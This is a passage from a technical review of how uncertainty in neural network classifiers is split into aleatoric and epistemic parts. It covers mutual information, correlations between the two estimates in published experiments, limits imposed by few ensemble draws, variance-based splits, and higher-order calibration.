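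The ratio can also be low when mutual information rises substantially. For the frozen network without the rank limit, mutual information rose 85%, from 0.039 to 0.072, with 50% random labels. The ratio was only 0.026 because the aleatoric estimate started close to zero and grew more than thirtyfold. The same could be true of the small network. With half of the labels random, a classifier that learned the noise perfectly would give the true class a probability of 0.55 and every other class 0.05, an entropy of 1.68 nats. If its entropy with clean labels were 0.1 nats, a ratio of 0.020 would correspond to a 32% change in mutual information.

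De Jong and colleagues found a similar problem with pretrained networks. They trained three copies of one pretrained ResNet-18 further on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates were very small, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. The score was 0.545, close to that of a network that returns its total uncertainty for both estimates. Networks that start from identical weights probably stay too similar to disagree in a useful way.

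### Whether the estimates differ from image to image

These tests average over a whole test set. Someone deciding whether to relabel an image or collect more like it needs the two estimates to differ for individual images. Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods to test this, including dropout, deep ensembles and several that need only one forward pass. Twelve of them return a distribution over predictions that the entropy formula can split into the two estimates.

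The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is 1 if both put the test images in the same order. On ImageNet it ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. For most methods, ranking images by epistemic uncertainty gives nearly the same list as ranking them by aleatoric uncertainty. A second family of formulas did not separate the two estimates any better.

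De Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation does not prove that the estimates fail to separate the two uncertainties. If ambiguous images also tend to be rare in the training set, their true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are both high, and even perfect estimates would be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues agree that this happens on ImageNet. They compare disagreement among human annotators with the networks' epistemic estimates, and put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most. But those epistemic estimates are themselves in question, and if they are poor, the true figure could be higher.

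Their better argument is an example of two measures that do differ, the Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of an ordinary softmax output. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Its rank correlation with the entropy was only 0.15. The distance was the best of all the methods at detecting corrupted photographs and had no relationship with annotator disagreement. However, they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

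Toure and Stephens, like de Jong and colleagues, suggest that pretraining may account for some of the ImageNet correlations, because Mucsányi and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50. It can't be the whole explanation because, according to de Jong and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 networks in the same study were trained from scratch and had even higher correlations.

### Why mutual information does not isolate ignorance

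Some of the overlap follows from the formula itself, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, by Wimmer and colleagues, sets out the main objections. The aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the total, which cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes. If the aleatoric part reaches this limit, the epistemic part has to be zero. This is reasonable if every draw has learned from many examples that the classes are equally likely. But the draws of a barely trained network also give every class equal probability, so their epistemic estimate is zero too.

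De Jong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes of points in a plane that overlap more and more towards the right. A dropout network had high epistemic uncertainty in the empty area to the left of the data but not in the equally empty area to the right, where its aleatoric estimate was already high.

Another objection is that mutual information measures disagreement between predictions rather than ignorance. If every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the total entropy is 0.693 and the average entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is 0.193. A person who knows nothing about the coin would therefore attribute 72% of the uncertainty to chance. If the person knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely, the mutual information rises to 0.693, although the person knows more. Wimmer and colleagues proposed that a good epistemic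 measure should be largest when all probabilities are equally likely, and mutual information fails this requirement. Sale and colleagues note that the requirement is controversial because statisticians disagree about whether a uniform distribution represents complete ignorance.

Epistemic uncertainty should also stay the same when all the predictions move by the same amount. Mutual information does not meet this requirement. Draws of 0.55 and 0.45 for "7" have a mutual information of 0.005, while draws of 0.95 and 0.85, which are equally far apart, have 0.0145. Label noise moves confident predictions towards the middle, so it can lower mutual information even when the draws differ as much as before. This may partly explain why the epistemic estimates of de Jong and colleagues fell when all the labels were random.

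### What a few draws can express

Using a small number of draws also links the two estimates. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* works out which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values $N$ draws can produce. With five draws and two classes, the aleatoric estimate is zero only if every draw is certain. The mutual information is then 0 if the draws agree, 0.500 if they split 4–1 and 0.673 if they split 3–2. Any value between 0 and 0.500 requires at least one uncertain draw, whose entropy raises the aleatoric estimate above zero.

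For a given total, the aleatoric part is smallest when all draws but one are certain and the last gives probabilities of $1-s$ and $s$. The paper proves this for two classes, for totals up to a limit, and conjectures a similar result for more. With $h(s)=-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)$, the two estimates are

$$A=\frac{h(s)}{N},\qquad I=h\!\left(\frac sN\right)-\frac{h(s)}{N}$$

With five draws, these formulas limit the epistemic share as follows:

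| $s$ | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.187 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.0144 | 0.0112 | 0.0032 | 22% |

So with five draws, most of the uncertainty for images the network classifies confidently must be counted as aleatoric, whatever its real source. With 50 draws, the epistemic share could be as high as 55% at the smallest total in the table. The restriction affects only aleatoric values below $\log(2)/N$, which is 0.139 for five draws and 0.014 for 50.

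Experiments in the same paper fit this account. The epistemic share fell as convolutional networks grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, reaching about 20% for the largest, and it rose with the number of draws. Larger networks make more confident predictions, which brings more images into the restricted region, and the paper presents this as one of the causes of the decline. A network that becomes more confident with more training data will tend to have a lower epistemic share for this reason alone, so a small ensemble is a poor choice for testing the effect of training-set size.

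The paper also reports results for networks trained on seven of ten classes, with the other three used as unfamiliar images. The aleatoric estimate often detected these images better than the epistemic one, although epistemic uncertainty should be better at this. De Jong and colleagues left out one class at a time and found similar results. For Flipout on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.625 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.579 with the epistemic one. For the ensemble, the two were close, at 0.689 and 0.701.

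### Variance for each label

Sale and colleagues reply to the objections of Wimmer and colleagues by applying the variance split to one label at a time. Shifting all the draws by the same amount does not change their variance, so draws of 0.55 and 0.45 have the same epistemic uncertainty as draws of 0.95 and 0.85.

The other objections remain. The total variance for a binary label cannot exceed 0.25, so an aleatoric variance of 0.25 still means that the epistemic variance is zero. For the coin with a completely unknown bias, the epistemic variance is 0.083, a third of the total. For the coin with either two heads or two tails, it is 0.25.

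Ignoring where the draws lie is a drawback for rare classes, whose variance is always small. The weighted sum of Toure and Stephens corrects for this, so that rare and common classes can be compared on equal terms, but it loses the property Sale and colleagues wanted, which is that the measure depends only on spread.

In de Jong and colleagues' ImageNet test, a split based on the variance between ensemble members scored 0.407, compared with 0.248 for the entropy split. The epistemic variance had a correlation of 0.635 with the label noise.

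In theory, epistemic variance should rise with label noise, because noisy labels carry less information about the weights. In the regression example with ten features and 99 examples, the epistemic variance is 0.1 when the noise variance is 1 and 0.39 when it is 4, so exact inference would fail the noise test if the measure is variance. Mutual information compares the epistemic variance with the noise, and it barely changes, from 0.048 to 0.046. A rise in epistemic variance is therefore not necessarily a fault. For mutual information, when there is plenty of data, it is reasonable to require that the estimate stay level as label noise rises.

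### Checking the split with several labels per image

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is correct. Ordinary calibration means, for example, that 70% of the images a classifier gives a 70% probability of being a 7 are sevens. It does not show why the other 30% are not.

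*Higher-order calibration* applies the same idea to the whole set of predictions. A Bayesian network is higher-order calibrated if, among all the images for which its draws give the same mixture of predictions, the images' true label probabilities also form that mixture. For example, if the draws are half (0.9, 0.1) and half (0.1, 0.9), then half of those images must have true probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over these images. The epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of the images' true probabilities from their mean.

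One label per image is not enough to check this condition. If a network treats a group of images alike and half of them have the label "7", they could all be smears that are equally likely to be labeled "7" or "1", or they could be an equal mixture of clear sevens and clear ones. Two independent labels per image would distinguish these cases, because annotators would disagree on about half of the smears but never on the clear digits.

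With two classes, the expected rate of disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2p(1-p)\big]$$

which is twice the average aleatoric variance. For the mixture of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives a rate of 18% and an aleatoric variance of 0.09, as in the earlier calculation for the crossed seven. Two labels per image are therefore enough to check the variance split. In general, the approximation improves as the number of labels $k$ grows, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$.

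The guarantee does not assume that the model is correct or the posterior exact, which is its main advantage over the theorems about exact inference. But it holds only on average over images with the same prediction, so a predictor that returned one fixed mixture for every image could satisfy it while giving no information about any single image. It also does not cover kinds of images missing from the calibration data, where epistemic uncertainty is most useful. The extra labels can also be impossible to get, because although several people can label the same photograph, a patient has only one health outcome.

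### Whether two categories are enough

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the aleatoric and epistemic categories cannot express everything researchers want from them, so the words have acquired several meanings. It separates a model's uncertainty about its prediction from the accuracy of that prediction and from the spread of the data. It proposes deriving the measure of uncertainty from a decision and the loss that a wrong decision would cause. Sale and colleagues also build their measures from a loss, but they keep the two categories.

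The paper also argues that mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove in the long run, and that the error can be large. In the earlier example, every draw gives (0.9, 0.1) for the smear, so the mutual information is zero, although more labeled smears would change the prediction a great deal.

*Position* makes a related argument about *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over the draws. Methods that measure only the spread of predictions miss this error, which the paper argues inflates the aleatoric estimate and deflates the epistemic one. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to $y=x^2$, the average squared bias is 0.089, so a model that learns its noise level from its errors would settle on a variance of 1.089 instead of the true 1. With more data, the epistemic variance shrinks towards zero, so nearly all of the model's own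 error ends up in the aleatoric estimate.

The tests of de Jong and colleagues would not detect this. A constant bias in the aleatoric estimate does not change its correlation with the error rate, so the straight line could score well even though its own error is counted as noise in the data.

*Position* also argues that existing methods capture only part of the variance, and that the part differs between methods. Deep ensembles, for example, mostly leave out the effect of the data sample. Epistemic estimates from an ensemble and from Bayes by Backprop can therefore differ for the same digit even if both are implemented correctly.
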